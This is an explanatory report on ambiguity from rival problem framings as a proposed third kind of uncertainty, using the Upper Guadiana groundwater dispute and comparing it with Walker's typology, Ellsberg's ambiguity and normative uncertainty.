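# Ambiguity from rival problem framings as a kind of uncertainty between people

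## What are frames, and what kinds of uncertainty were recognised before?

Water management researchers Marcela Brugnach, Art Dewulf and their colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that arises when there are several defensible ways of understanding the same issue at once. They developed the idea in the 2000s while studying how the many users of a river basin try to manage it together. They argued that people can be unsure what to do about a river even when the measurements are good, because they disagree about what is wrong with it. More measurement does little to resolve this uncertainty, so the group looked to negotiation and joint learning instead. In other fields, "ambiguity" can mean vague wording or unknown probabilities.

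Dewulf (2012), in *Uncertainty of a third kind*, described two framings of a water shortage on the Guadiana, a river that rises in central Spain. In one, the problem is insufficient supply: agriculture needs water, farmers have a right to pump it, and transferring water to another province makes matters worse. In the other, the problem is excessive consumption: farming disturbs a valuable wetland, European Union policies favour unsuitable crops, and farmers pump illegally while the authorities fail to enforce the law.

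Different unknowns matter under each description. Someone who sees a lack of supply will want to know how much rain the coming years will bring and what it would cost to store or import more water, and will think of reservoirs, pipelines and an end to the transfer. Someone who sees excessive consumption will ask how many wells have no permit, how much water the wetland needs to survive and what farmers would plant under other subsidies, and will think of inspections, quotas and a change in farm policy. A perfect rainfall forecast would greatly help someone planning a reservoir but would be of little use to someone who wants the illegal wells shut.

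Pumping appears in both accounts, as a right in one and an offence in the other, and a court could decide which wells are lawful. A way of seeing a problem can therefore include factual claims that evidence can test. But no court ruling on the wells can settle whether the wetland is part of the problem.

### Uncertainty divided by its nature

Scholars who advise governments had classified uncertainties for years before anyone proposed ambiguity as a separate kind. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) tried to bring the competing typologies together for analysts who use models to support policy. They define uncertainty broadly, as any departure from complete determinism, an ideal they consider out of reach. They describe each uncertainty along three dimensions. The most important here is its nature, meaning whether it comes from our imperfect knowledge or from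 variation in the thing we study.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and more research could in principle reduce it. For example, a traveller who does not know what a packed suitcase weighs can find out with a bathroom scale. Ontological uncertainty comes from the variable or chaotic behaviour of the system itself, and research cannot remove it. A player who knows the exact odds of a fair die still does not know what the next roll will be. Dewulf calls this second kind unpredictability. Walker and colleagues call it "variability", mention "aleatory" as another name, and trace it to the randomness of natural processes, people who do not act as they say they will, the dynamics of whole societies, and technological surprise.

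Most real cases mix the two, as in an example the paper takes from earlier work. Hospital records could give the exact distribution of birth weights in Washington, D.C., in the year 2000. An analyst who knew that distribution would still face variability, because babies differ in weight. For the year 2020, which was then well in the future, the analyst would also be unsure of the distribution itself.

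Distinguishing epistemic from ontological uncertainty helps in deciding whether to commission research. Research may be worthwhile when the uncertainty is epistemic, but it may not help when the uncertainty is ontological, and a plan that can survive several outcomes is then a better investment. Walker and colleagues caution that it can be hard to tell which part of an uncertainty is reducible, and that research sometimes increases uncertainty by uncovering unforeseen complications.

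Their other two dimensions are location and level. Location is where uncertainty enters a model, such as the choice of what to include (which they call context), the model's structure, its inputs or its parameters. Level is how far knowledge falls short, on a scale from determinism to total ignorance, with statistical uncertainty, scenarios without probabilities and recognised ignorance in between.

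The quarrel over the Guadiana falls mostly under context in this scheme. Walker and colleagues knew that the people around a decision often perceive reality differently and may never agree on a single definition of the problem, and they advised analysts to build reasonable alternative framings into the analysis. Yet they treated this as a place where uncertainty enters a model. They recognised only two natures of uncertainty, and listed "ambiguities" among the things that make knowledge imperfect. In a figure caption, they describe ambiguity in the formulation of a problem as something that leads analysts to answer the wrong question, which suggests that there was a right one. This view is sensible for a modeller, and they say that they write from the modeller's side and leave out the policymaker's uncertainty about how to value the results.

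### Frames in one head and frames between people

A frame is a way of understanding a situation that determines what the problem is, what it includes and who has a say. Dewulf describes it as a mix of facts, interests, norms and values that also determines where people look for solutions. On this view, a problem is a gap between the present situation and a desired one, and people construct that gap by choosing what to compare with what.

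He distinguishes three ways in which two people's frames can differ. They may draw the boundary of the issue differently, so that only one of them counts European crop policy as part of the Guadiana problem. They may agree on what the issue includes but differ on whether the farms or the wetland are at its centre. Or they may disagree about which element is part of the other. For example, one may see the wetland as one more user of a farming region's water, while the other sees farming as one of several activities in the wetland's catchment.

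Researchers disagree about what sort of thing a frame is. *Disentangling approaches to framing in conflict and negotiation research* (Dewulf, Gray and colleagues, 2009) traces much of the confusion in its field to this disagreement. In the cognitive account, a frame is a set of expectations that a person carries in their head from one situation to the next. In the interactional account, a frame is a meaning that people negotiate as they deal with one another. In the classic illustration, from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, monkeys bite each other and establish through their behaviour towards one another whether the biting is a fight or a game. The paper combines these two accounts with three things people may be framing (the issue, their identities and relationships, or the interaction itself) to arrive at six approaches.

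In *Between representation and narration*, the policy scholar Kathrin Braun observes that researchers define frames in much the same words but use them very differently. Some code interviews or texts to recover a mental structure that they suppose lies behind the words. Others follow the sociologist Erving Goffman, who located frames in activity and saw them as answers to the participants' own question, "What is going on here?"

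Brugnach and Dewulf use the interactional account because they wanted to explain what happens to different frames when the people who hold them start to work together, a question Dewulf (2005) investigated in his doctoral thesis, *Issue framing in multi-actor contexts*. If frames were fixed mental structures, there would be little to investigate, since the parties could only trade concessions or outvote each other. The remedy the group favoured also presupposes that frames can change when people meet. In *Integrated management of natural resources*, Dewulf, Craps and colleagues (2005) wrote that the parties should acknowledge and connect one another's frames, and that some or all would have to revise or enlarge their own.

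This is a choice of method more than a finding about how people think, and the group does not follow it strictly. The 2012 slides call a frame a "selective representation of reality" and show it as one person's way of arranging the elements of an issue, which is how the cognitive account describes frames. This inconsistency does limited harm, because people clearly arrive at a meeting with habitual ways of seeing an issue, and the interactional account need only add that the meeting can change them.

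In *Taking meaningful decisions*, his inaugural lecture at Wageningen University, Dewulf (2019) recalled a family holiday at a Scottish campsite beside a rising river. Guests who had known the place for years said that the water sometimes reached one side of the site and that his family should be fine. The managers cleared the lower half. Then a fire crew that had seen the flooding upstream warned that the whole site could be under water in two hours and ordered everybody out. The water reached the tent in twenty minutes. Dewulf tells the story to show that people work out what is happening by talking, watching and acting at the same time. But the fire crew knew more than the guests, and it soon became clear who was right. His example of the Peruvian highlands is different, because they are a source of water for the cities downstream, a living space for local communities and a hotspot of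 biodiversity, and no later event will show which of these a decision about them is really about.

### Why this is different from a "framing effect"

Many readers will know "framing" from psychology, where it has a narrower meaning. The standard experiment comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 Americans. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both programmes would save 200 people on average, but 72 per cent chose the certain one. When a second group read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths, most chose the gamble.

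That result is disturbing only because the two wordings describe identical outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman assume that rational choices must be consistent, and the experimenter can check both versions against one correct numerical formulation of the problem. A respondent who sees that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome has a reason to reconsider.

In the Guadiana, "insufficient supply" and "excessive consumption" describe different sets of outcomes, unlike the two wordings in the disease experiment, because only one account includes the wetland. A farmer who fully understood the conservationist's description would not thereby discover a mistake in his own. Either of them may be wrong about particular facts, but the difference between their frames is not evidence of that. In the disease experiment, by contrast, the reversal itself shows that something has gone wrong.

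### Where the idea came from

One root of this idea is the study of policy. *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (Rein and Schon, 1991) discusses stubborn controversies, such as those over nuclear arms, welfare and the status of women, which evidence seldom resolves. Elections or bargaining may settle them for a while, but they return in a new form. Rein and Schon argue that the usual separation of facts from values does not explain such disputes, because the participants build their problems out of frames that already combine facts, values, theories and interests. As a result, the participants also "disagree about the nature of their disagreements". If so, an outsider who says that a dispute is really about facts, or really about values, may be taking a side in it.

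The other root was the work of Karl Weick, an organisational theorist. He separated uncertainty, meaning a lack of information, from equivocality, in which two or more interpretations could each reasonably explain what is happening. In a line that Dewulf quotes, the problem is then "too many meanings, not too few". People who lack information look for more facts, but people facing equivocality can collect facts for a long time without getting any clearer, because each new fact fits more than one interpretation.

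In 2005 Dewulf and colleagues applied these ideas to natural resources and defined ambiguity as the existence of two or more equally plausible interpretations. Dewulf credits that paper with the division in his slides of uncertainty into three natures, which are unpredictability, incomplete knowledge and ambiguity. Unpredictability is a feature of the state of the world, incomplete knowledge is a feature of a person's state of mind, and ambiguity is a feature of what he calls the "state-of-society", which ranges from unanimous clarity to total confusion. In 2019 Dewulf repeated a later definition of ambiguity, as the existence of several valid and sometimes conflicting ways of framing a problem. This definition is less strict, because a frame can be valid without being as plausible as its rival.

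Dewulf and his co-authors departed from Weick in one respect, by treating too many meanings as a kind of uncertainty rather than as something distinct from it. They have not always done so. In the same 2019 lecture, Dewulf lists missing or uncertain information and ambiguity as separate reasons why decisions about Lima's water are so hard.

NeWater, a large project that the European Union funded under its sixth research framework programme, gave the group the means to develop the idea. According to NeWater's *Summary Activity Report* (2009), the project ran for 50 months from January 2005, and Claudia Pahl-Wostl of the University of Osnabrück coordinated it. It aimed to help water managers move from prevailing practice to more adaptive strategies, and it had seven river catchments as case studies, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Brugnach and Dewulf both worked on it. One product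 was a 118-page report by Dewulf, Francois and colleagues (2008), *The role of uncertainty, ambiguity and framing in transition to adaptive management*, whose subtitle gives the three natures of uncertainty in everyday words: knowing too little, accepting not to know, and knowing too differently. In the same year the group redefined uncertainty as a relation between a person and what that person needs to know.

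### Two disputes about AI

Two long-running arguments over the risks of artificial intelligence look, at first sight, like the quarrel over the Guadiana. The first sets present harms against existential risk. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, through discrimination, surveillance, fraud or loss of work, for example. Existential risk is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second argument is between a capability framing, in which risk lies in what a model can do, whoever holds it, and a misuse framing, in which risk lies in what people do with a model and in the conditions around its use.

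## What does it mean to say that uncertainty lies between people?

In *Toward a Relational Concept of Uncertainty*, Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues (2008) made ambiguity part of a general account of uncertainty. Water managers had begun to adopt more flexible strategies, but the group thought they had not always changed how they thought about uncertainty. The paper defines uncertainty as the lack of "a unique and complete understanding" of the system people are trying to manage.

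Under this definition, there is uncertainty whenever an understanding of the system is incomplete or not unique. It is incomplete when measurements are missing, or when no measurement could predict how the system will behave. It is not unique when several people understand the system differently and can each defend their view. Walker and colleagues had defined uncertainty as a departure from complete determinism, so by their definition a modeller with a perfect forecast would have no uncertainty. Under the 2008 definition, the town that commissioned the forecast could still be uncertain, because half its people might think the modeller had answered the wrong question.

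The definition covers ambiguity because it includes the word "unique". Suppose that the farmers on the Guadiana have a full account of the area as farmland, and the conservationists have a full account of it as wetland. Combining the two would not produce a single, more complete account, because the groups disagree about what the account should describe. The next section examines the objection that this is plain disagreement under another name.

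### One well and three relationships

The account has three elements: an object of knowledge, one or more knowing actors, and the relationships between them. The object is the whole system that somebody has to manage, including its people, technology and water. On the Guadiana, it would include the pumps, crop subsidies and farmers' habits as well as the aquifer. A knowledge relationship is the way a decision maker relates to the object of knowledge.

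Suppose a farmer in the basin owns an unlicensed well and knows roughly how many hours he ran the pump last summer. The water authority does not know this, and may not know that the well exists. The uncertainty depends on who is asking and what they have to decide, so it would be odd to describe it as a feature of the well.

Brugnach and colleagues distinguish three uncertain relationships, all of which can arise around this one well. The first is incomplete knowledge. The authority does not know how much water the farmer pumps, but an inspector with a meter could find out. The second is unpredictability. Neither the farmer nor the authority can predict the rain of the next five winters, which will decide how far the water table falls. The third is multiple knowledge frames, their term for ambiguity. The farmer sees himself as using something he owns, while the authority sees him as taking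 something that belongs to the public. A meter reading would not resolve this difference, because it would be the same for both of them.

The three relationships correspond to the epistemic uncertainty, ontological uncertainty and ambiguity described in the previous section. The 2008 paper adds the person who has to decide. A list of unknowns about a river basin could be extended indefinitely, and most of them affect nobody's choices. If uncertainty is a relationship, the analyst has to ask whose uncertainty it is and what that person is trying to do before deciding whether it deserves attention.

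### A separate scale for each

If these are different kinds of uncertainty, having more or less of each should mean something different. *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* (Dewulf and Biesbroek, 2018) gives each its own scale. Epistemic uncertainty runs from perfect knowledge to total ignorance, ontological uncertainty from completely deterministic to completely chaotic behaviour, and ambiguity, as in Dewulf's earlier slides, from unanimous clarity to total confusion.

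A case can therefore be high on one scale and low on another. If the authority put a meter on every well in the Guadiana, it would know almost everything about the pumping, but people in the valley could remain as divided as before. A village may also agree unanimously that the dam upstream causes its floods while knowing nothing about how the dam operates. The village would then have very little ambiguity but a great deal of ignorance, and its shared belief might well be wrong.

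Clarity on this scale means only that people agree, so less ambiguity is not always better. One party can produce unanimity by excluding the others from the discussion. A new party with a legitimate concern, such as the first ecologist to speak up for a wetland, increases ambiguity but may improve the decision.

The scale is also hard to use as a measure, because Dewulf and Biesbroek name its two ends but give no rule for placing a case between them. Counting frames would not be enough, since two frames with nothing in common may block a decision that five overlapping ones would allow. For now, observers have to judge whether one case is more ambiguous than another, and they may disagree.

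### The Upper Guadiana, before and after frames

The 2008 paper illustrates its approach with the Upper Guadiana basin, the source of the two framings in the previous section. *Identifying Uncertainty Guidelines for Supporting Policy Making in Water Management* (van der Keur, Brugnach and colleagues, 2010) describes the same case in more detail. Dewulf also co-authored that paper.

The basin covers about 16,000 square kilometres of dry plateau. According to *Sticks and Carrots*, a history of groundwater policy in the area (Closas, Molle and Hernández-Mora, 2017), farmers there once kept sheep and grew cereals and vines without irrigation. From the 1960s they drilled deeper and bought stronger pumps, and by the late 1970s they were planting more maize, sugar beet and alfalfa, which all need a lot of water. The state helped by settling farmers on newly irrigated land and subsidising irrigation.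 By the mid-1980s farmers were irrigating between 105,000 and 135,000 hectares from the main aquifer alone.

Irrigation made a poor region prosperous, but it also drained the wetlands that depended on the groundwater. In the Tablas de Daimiel, a national park, the flooded area shrank from 1,800 hectares in the 1960s to as little as 15 in 2009. Limits on pumping affect many households because most farms are small; during the expansion, 44 per cent had less than five hectares.

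In 1985 a new Water Law turned groundwater from a private right into a public good. Many farmers rejected the law, saying nobody could take that right from them. According to Van der Keur and colleagues, some farmers complied and now pump within a quota, while others kept pumping outside the law, and the authorities cannot feasibly control how much they take. (The paper calls this second group "law-abiding", apparently by mistake.) The regional and national governments therefore have to manage the water without knowing how much there is or how much users can safely extract.

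The problem extends beyond this basin. *Illegal water use in Spain* (2006) cites an environment ministry figure of 510,000 illegal wells across the country. It estimates that they take at least 3,600 million cubic metres of water a year, and describes even that figure as probably too low.

Besides the two groups of farmers and the governments, the dispute involves environmental groups, a regional agriculture administration that fears for jobs and income, and news media that blame the farmers. The European Union is also involved because its farm policy affects which crops are profitable.

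Van der Keur and colleagues interviewed researchers who had worked in the basin to find out where uncertainty arises in managing it. They labelled the sources of uncertainty, separating data and models from multiple frames, so the list can be drawn up twice. The middle column below lists questions that arise even if everybody shares one view of the problem. The right-hand column lists those that appear when different frames are included as well.

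| Subject | Before frames are considered | After frames are considered |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | How much water is available? | Is water scarce, or do the authorities manage it badly? |
| Pumping | How many illegal wells are there, and how much do they take? | Is the water a farmer's by right, or does it belong to the public? |
| Monitoring | What should the authorities measure, and how reliable are the data? | Is closer surveillance, for example by remote sensing, acceptable? |
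| Water rights | What will it cost to carry out the plan for the basin? | Should the state acquire private rights, and should it tax farmers who sell them? |
| Recovery | If groundwater rises, is that because of the measures or the rain? | Why should farmers alone have to change their behaviour? |

More monitoring is the obvious remedy for the questions in the middle column, but the right-hand column shows why it may be difficult. Tighter control of illegal pumping threatens the farmers who depend on it. As van der Keur and colleagues point out, it also treats farmers in general as solely responsible for the shortage. An agency that counts irrigated fields from the air may believe it is only collecting data, but many farmers will see it as acting on the other side's view of the problem.

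This changes what the authorities ought to do. If the trouble is missing knowledge, they should find the wells, improve the models and enforce the quotas. Brugnach and colleagues argue that solutions can also come from reframing the problem to give it a different meaning, as well as from reducing uncertainty. On the Guadiana, that might mean asking how the district could earn a living from less water, a question that farmers and conservationists could work on together. The 2010 paper also recommends bringing the parties into the process and making their different views visible to everyone, but it is more guarded about the outcome, finding no easy solution that would benefit both the wetlands and the farms.

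None of this shows that the approach works. The 2008 paper presents its example only as an illustration, and nobody compared the Guadiana with a similar basin where the authorities had ignored frames. The frames in the 2010 list are also second-hand, because they come from interviews with researchers about what farmers and officials think.

Other scholars of the same aquifer explain the deadlock with little or no mention of frames. Closas and colleagues blame weak enforcement, fragmented politics, a difficult change to the licensing of wells, and a lack of trust and dialogue between water users and the state. *Revisiting groundwater overdraft based on the experience of the Mancha Occidental Aquifer* traces most of the social and environmental conflicts to widespread illegal water use. These explanations are compatible with ambiguity, since a farmer who thinks the 1985 law took something from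 him has a reason to ignore it. But a farmer who accepts the law and pumps illegally because nobody will stop him looks the same from outside. His conflict with the authority would be one of interests, and joint discussion of the problem would do little to change it. To know how much of the deadlock comes from ambiguity, researchers would have to find out how many illegal pumpers are of each kind.

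The aquifer's water levels began to recover in 2010, but Closas and colleagues link the recovery to an unusually wet run of years and doubt that policy caused it. Nobody can therefore cite the recovery as evidence for enforcement, subsidies or dialogue. It also shows that the question in the last row of the middle column, whether a rise would be due to the measures or to the rain, was a good one.

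### Turning one relationship into another

If uncertainty is a relationship, a person can change it without changing the river. The subtitle of the 2008 paper ends with "accepting not to know", which describes one such change. Suppose the water authority has spent years trying to find out how much water the illegal wells take. It has treated this as incomplete knowledge and put off a decision until it has a figure. It may eventually accept that no reliable figure will come in time. It can then treat the amount as unpredictable, like the weather, and write rules that would work across the whole plausible range, such as quotas that tighten automatically whenever the water table drops below a certain level.

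The authority now asks which rules would hold up however much the wells take, instead of asking how much they take. The wells themselves have not become random, so the authority may give up too soon on something it could have found out. Dewulf and Biesbroek use methane escaping from the Arctic Ocean to show how hard it can be to judge whether more research would help. Scientists may understand the methane poorly because they have not studied it enough, or because it varies too much for anyone to predict. A government that guesses wrongly will either pay for research that cannot succeed or go without research that could have.

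Changes can also go in other directions. A dam lets engineers largely control an unpredictable flow, so construction reduces an uncertainty that no research could have removed. Research on a contested subject can increase ambiguity. Dewulf and Biesbroek warn that more knowledge about the impacts of nanotechnology might intensify the debate over it when people already frame the issue differently. On the Guadiana, a survey of the wetland's birds could strengthen conservationists' case for putting the wetland at the centre of the problem and make farmers suspicious of the survey.

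A water manager probably gains most when ambiguity turns into incomplete knowledge. While the parties disagree about whether the wetland is part of the problem, a study of how much water it needs will persuade few of them. If they come to agree that it is, the same study answers a question they all have, and it becomes worth paying for. This suggests that the order in which a manager deals with the uncertainties can matter as much as the remedy chosen for each.

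### Uncertainty as a state of society

The 2008 paper treats all three kinds of uncertainty as relationships between a decision-maker and a system. Dewulf and Biesbroek's 2018 paper keeps the three kinds but returns to the division in Dewulf's slides between the world, a person's mind and society, and describes ambiguity as a "state of society". They argue that several frames imply several people doing the framing, so no single person's mind can contain all of the ambiguity.

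The difference between the two views matters when we ask who is uncertain. Every farmer and every conservationist on the Guadiana may be sure of their own account. On the 2018 view, the situation in the valley is still ambiguous, and an interviewer who met only one of them would miss the ambiguity. The 2008 view suggests that the uncertain person is an official who hears both accounts and must decide. If that official had never heard of the wetland, it would be hard to say that the conservationists' frame made them uncertain, though the valley would be just as divided.

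The change also affects what "accepting not to know" can mean. An authority can change its own relationship to the illegal wells by deciding to stop counting them, but that decision cannot make the wells chaotic by nature. On the 2018 view, acceptance changes only how the authority treats the uncertainty, not what kind of uncertainty it is.

The group has not always classified ambiguity in the same way. In the 2010 paper on the Guadiana and the Rhine, van der Keur and colleagues, including Brugnach and Dewulf, list multiple frames among the sources of uncertainty, next to data and models. They recognise only two natures of uncertainty, epistemic and ontological, and put diversity in values and beliefs under the ontological one. Dewulf and Biesbroek report that Walker and two co-authors made ambiguity a third nature in the same year, revising a 2003 scheme in which Walker and others had recognised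 only two.

### Three things people can frame differently

The main novelty of Dewulf and Biesbroek's 2018 paper is a grid that crosses the three natures of uncertainty with three objects, meaning the things people are uncertain about. The objects come from the policy scholars Joop Koppenjan and Erik-Hans Klijn. The first is the substance of an issue, which covers the problem, its causes and its solutions. The second is strategy, or what the other parties are doing and will do. The third is institutions, the formal and informal rules under which everybody acts. Ambiguity takes up three of the grid's nine cells.

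This section has mostly described substantive ambiguity, in which people frame the issue differently, so nobody can assume that the others are trying to solve the same problem. On the Guadiana, some say that water is scarce, while others say that it is not scarce, only poorly administered.

Strategic ambiguity concerns the meaning of someone's actions. One party may see its own move as an unavoidable defence, while another sees it as an aggressive provocation. Dewulf and Biesbroek also give the example of a politician who stops a subsidy programme, whom others may describe as untrustworthy, firm, cowardly or responsible. The uncertainty is about what sort of act this was, and therefore about how far to trust the politician next time, rather than about what the politician did or what will follow from it. The Spanish government's acquisition of water rights could be an example, since a farmer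 may see it as an attempt to take control of the water, while an official sees it as an attempt to save the aquifer.

Strategic ambiguity differs from ordinary doubt about other people's plans. The countries along the Nile are unsure what their neighbours intend to do about large new water projects. The paper treats that as strategic uncertainty too, but at least some of it comes from missing information and would disappear if the governments shared their plans. With strategic ambiguity, the parties can disagree about whether plans are hostile even when those plans are public.

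Institutional ambiguity arises when people read the rules differently. Rules must be general to cover many situations, so someone has to decide whether a rule was meant for a particular situation. Important criteria may also lack a clear definition. Dewulf and Biesbroek distinguish this ambiguity from not knowing the rules, which a lawyer can correct. Further study of the rules will not help two parties who know the text equally well but disagree about what it requires.

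The 1985 Water Law shows both how this can happen and where the cells overlap. The farmers who rejected the law knew about it but denied that a law could remove a right they already had, which is a dispute about the rules. That dispute depends on whether groundwater is property or a shared resource, so it is also about the substance of the problem. Dewulf and Biesbroek acknowledge that institutional ambiguity may involve substantive ambiguity, and that it is not always clear which uncertainty is present.

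The distinction is still useful in practice because a court could settle the legal part of the dispute. A judgment would establish which wells the water authority may close, though it might not make closing them any easier. When van der Keur and colleagues wrote, the basin already had a plan, but politicians, fearing social unrest, had not decided to enforce it.

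## Is this ambiguity a kind of uncertainty, or only disagreement?

A farmer on the Guadiana is certain that the water is his, and an official is equally certain that it belongs to the public. They disagree, but neither is obviously uncertain. Brugnach, Dewulf and their colleagues nevertheless count such a situation as uncertain, and hold that this uncertainty differs in kind from both ignorance and chance. Their claim is easier to judge after setting aside several other things that people call ambiguity.

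### Other things called ambiguity

Economists usually use "ambiguity" to mean unknown probabilities. This usage comes from Ellsberg (1961). *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes choices in which many reasonable people depart from the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. In the best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets on the colour of a single ball.

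| Bet | If red (30 balls) | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Both choices look prudent because A wins exactly one time in three and D two times in three, while the chances for B and C depend on the unknown mix. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers A to B seems to think red is more likely than black. C and D both pay out on yellow, so someone who prefers D to C seems to think black is more likely than red. Savage's theory rules out this pair of preferences because yellow pays the same within each pair of bets and so should make no difference. When Ellsberg tried such problems on colleagues, Savage was among those who broke the rule and stood by their choices.

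Ellsberg suggested that people mix their best estimate of a bet's value with its worst case, and give the estimate more weight the more they trust it. Suppose a player guesses that there are 30 balls of each colour but gives that guess only half the weight. A is then worth about $33 to the player, B $17, C $50 and D $67, so the player makes the common choices of A over B and D over C.

One person alone can face the ambiguity Ellsberg describes. Everyone who looks at his urn agrees that it holds three colours and that $100 is better than nothing, and anyone could end the uncertainty by counting the balls. In this report's terms, Ellsberg's ambiguity is epistemic uncertainty about probabilities.

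People can disagree without there being ambiguity in Brugnach's sense. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, an experiment with American insurers, distinguishes two situations. In "imprecise ambiguity", groups of experts agree on a range for a probability but not on a single figure. In "conflict ambiguity", each group gives a precise figure and the figures differ. The groups in the second case may all be confident, but they are answering the same question, so their dispute is empirical.

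In everyday speech, a word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. One person at a water meeting may use "drought" for a lack of rain and another for an empty reservoir. If they stop arguing once they notice this, they never really disagreed. If they go on to argue about which condition should entitle farmers to aid, they have a dispute that agreeing on a definition of "drought" will not settle.

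A closer parallel in the study of risk comes from Ortwin Renn, who worked on the classification of risks with Andreas Klinke. He distinguishes interpretative ambiguity, in which people read the same assessment differently, from normative ambiguity, in which they dispute what risk is acceptable. Two toxicologists might agree that a pesticide slightly alters an enzyme in trout but disagree over whether the change counts as harm, which would be interpretative ambiguity. If they agreed that it was harmful but disagreed over whether a better harvest justified it, that would be normative ambiguity. Both kinds arise after someone has made an assessment, whereas Brugnach's frames also affect what people choose to assess. Renn also treats ambiguity as distinct from uncertainty, so his work does not support the claim that it is a third kind of uncertainty.

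Philosophers of risk speak of normative uncertainty. Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020), in *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties*, define it as a situation in which incompatible options are each partly defensible on moral grounds, or in which no option is fully defensible. They give four sources:

- People may not know which moral norms will apply in future. After a flood in 1916, the Dutch closed off a large estuary for safety, destroying its ecology and cutting fishing villages off from the sea. When they began closing others after the flood of 1953, opposition grew until they built a more expensive movable barrier across the Eastern Scheldt.
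- Moral theories may give different answers. In the Mekong Delta, farmers behind high dikes can grow three rice crops a year, while poorer farmers behind low dikes can safely grow two. A government that wanted the largest harvest would support the first group, and one that put the worst-off first would support the second.
- People may rank or interpret a value differently, as when they all want a "sustainable" energy supply but mean different things by it.
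- Knowledge may be incomplete, or open to several readings, in a way that matters morally.

Taebi and colleagues accept that some of these cases could also count as ambiguity, and they set the difference aside as semantic. Jan Kwakkel, one of the three, had co-written the 2010 revision that made ambiguity a third nature of uncertainty. The difference is more than semantic, though, because one person alone can be normatively uncertain, whereas ambiguity, at least in Dewulf's later work, requires several people with different frames. A planner in the Mekong might know every fact, face no opposition and still be unsure whether to favour the harvest or the poorest farmers.

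### The argument for a third nature

*Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* gives the case for a separate kind in a single sentence. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ambiguity concerns a different phenomenon, because it is a state of society and not of a mind or of the world.
2. People assess its degree on a separate scale.
3. It calls for different strategies, which align frames or help people make sense of an issue together instead of adding information.
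4. Ambiguity is therefore a third nature of uncertainty.

These premises may show that ambiguity differs from ignorance and chance, but they do not show that it is uncertainty. A feud between two neighbours is also a matter of relations between people. It has its own scale, from friendship to hatred, and calls for a mediator more than for research, but nobody would call it a third nature of uncertainty.

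The authors can fill this gap with the 2008 definition, under which the lack of a unique understanding is already uncertainty. But anyone who thinks ambiguity is only disagreement will reject that definition for the same reason, so the premises need to be tested one at a time.

### Who is uncertain when everybody is sure?

The group gave two answers: a decision maker's relationship to the system (2008) and a state of society (2018). Each covers cases that the other leaves out.

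On the 2018 account, a divided valley is still ambiguous even if nobody has to decide for it as a whole, but on the 2008 account there is then no decision maker who could be uncertain. A landowner who has to decide alone what to do with a marsh might be convinced by two views of it, as potential farmland and as a habitat. On the 2008 account, she could face multiple knowledge frames. Dewulf and Biesbroek tie multiple frames to multiple people, so on their 2018 account her hesitation is not a state of society.

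The two answers therefore agree only when a society is divided and somebody who takes both sides seriously has to act on its behalf. Water managers are often in that position, which may be why the difference has caused little trouble in practice.

The dispute also depends on what one takes uncertainty to be. Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, point out that some authors equate it with doubt, while others include the sources of doubt, such as randomness and imprecision. If uncertainty is doubt, a farmer who has none is not uncertain, and adding a confident conservationist does not change this. (He may still be mistaken. As Norton and colleagues observe, being certain does not make a judgement correct.)

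However, a strict definition of uncertainty as doubt would exclude more than ambiguity. It would also exclude ontological uncertainty, such as the natural variation in a river's flow, which exists whether or not anyone has doubts about it. This variation is called uncertainty because it gives anyone who must predict the flow a reason to be unsure. A defender of ambiguity can argue similarly that when people in a valley frame its problem differently, anyone who must act for the valley has a reason to be unsure what to do.

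This is a good reply, but the parallel is not exact. A variable river gives everyone who must predict it a reason for doubt, but a divided society does so only for people who think more than one frame deserves some weight. Suppose a survey tells an official exactly who holds which view and how each group would respond to every possible measure. This removes her uncertainty about other people's reactions, which was ordinary missing information, but she may still not know what the measure is supposed to achieve. Brugnach and Ingram (2012), in *Ambiguity*, describe this remaining difficulty when they say that, under ambiguity, neither the problem nor its solutions are clear. A convinced conservationist in her position would not have this difficulty, although the valley would be just as divided.

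In one sense, a group can be uncertain even when none of its members is. If a committee of twelve splits evenly, it is natural to say that the committee does not know what to do, even though every member has decided. This is probably the best way to understand ambiguity as a state of society, but it applies only to people who have to act together. Two strangers who hold opposing views of the Guadiana and will never share a decision about it simply disagree.

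### Do a separate scale and remedy make a separate kind?

Positions on the scale that Dewulf and Biesbroek propose are difficult to measure, and its two ends, unanimous clarity and total confusion, are not opposites. "Unanimous" describes how many people agree, while "confusion" describes how well they understand what is going on. In the standard example of ambiguity, two organised camps disagree about what is wrong with the river, and each is clear about its own view. They are neither unanimous nor confused, so it is hard to say where the example belongs on the scale.

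A better scale would not be enough to show that ambiguity is a new kind of uncertainty either, because one kind can have more than one scale. Norton and colleagues list several ways to express how credible a value is. An analyst can sort values into possible and impossible, add a middle class of doubtful ones, grade them by degree or give each a probability. A hydrologist could use any of these to describe the same missing knowledge about an aquifer.

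The premise about strategies is stronger. Norton and colleagues criticised Walker and colleagues' scheme for not connecting its classes to methods, and argued that a classification should be judged by how well it guides analysis in particular cases. By that standard, a category is useful if it stops an agency from paying for irrelevant studies. But a useful category need not pick out a distinct kind of thing, because the same remedy can suit different problems.

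An empirical dispute can resist new information and call for dialogue, just as ambiguity is supposed to. Brugnach and Ingram describe Native American and rural Hispanic communities that had lived in the American Southwest for centuries but could not assert their water rights because they lacked hydrological data on past flows and uses. They relied on oral history and direct experience, and they learned to distrust official figures. How much water a particular ditch carried a hundred years ago is a question of fact, but more official data may not settle it while one side distrusts the people who produce the data. The parties may need to investigate together.

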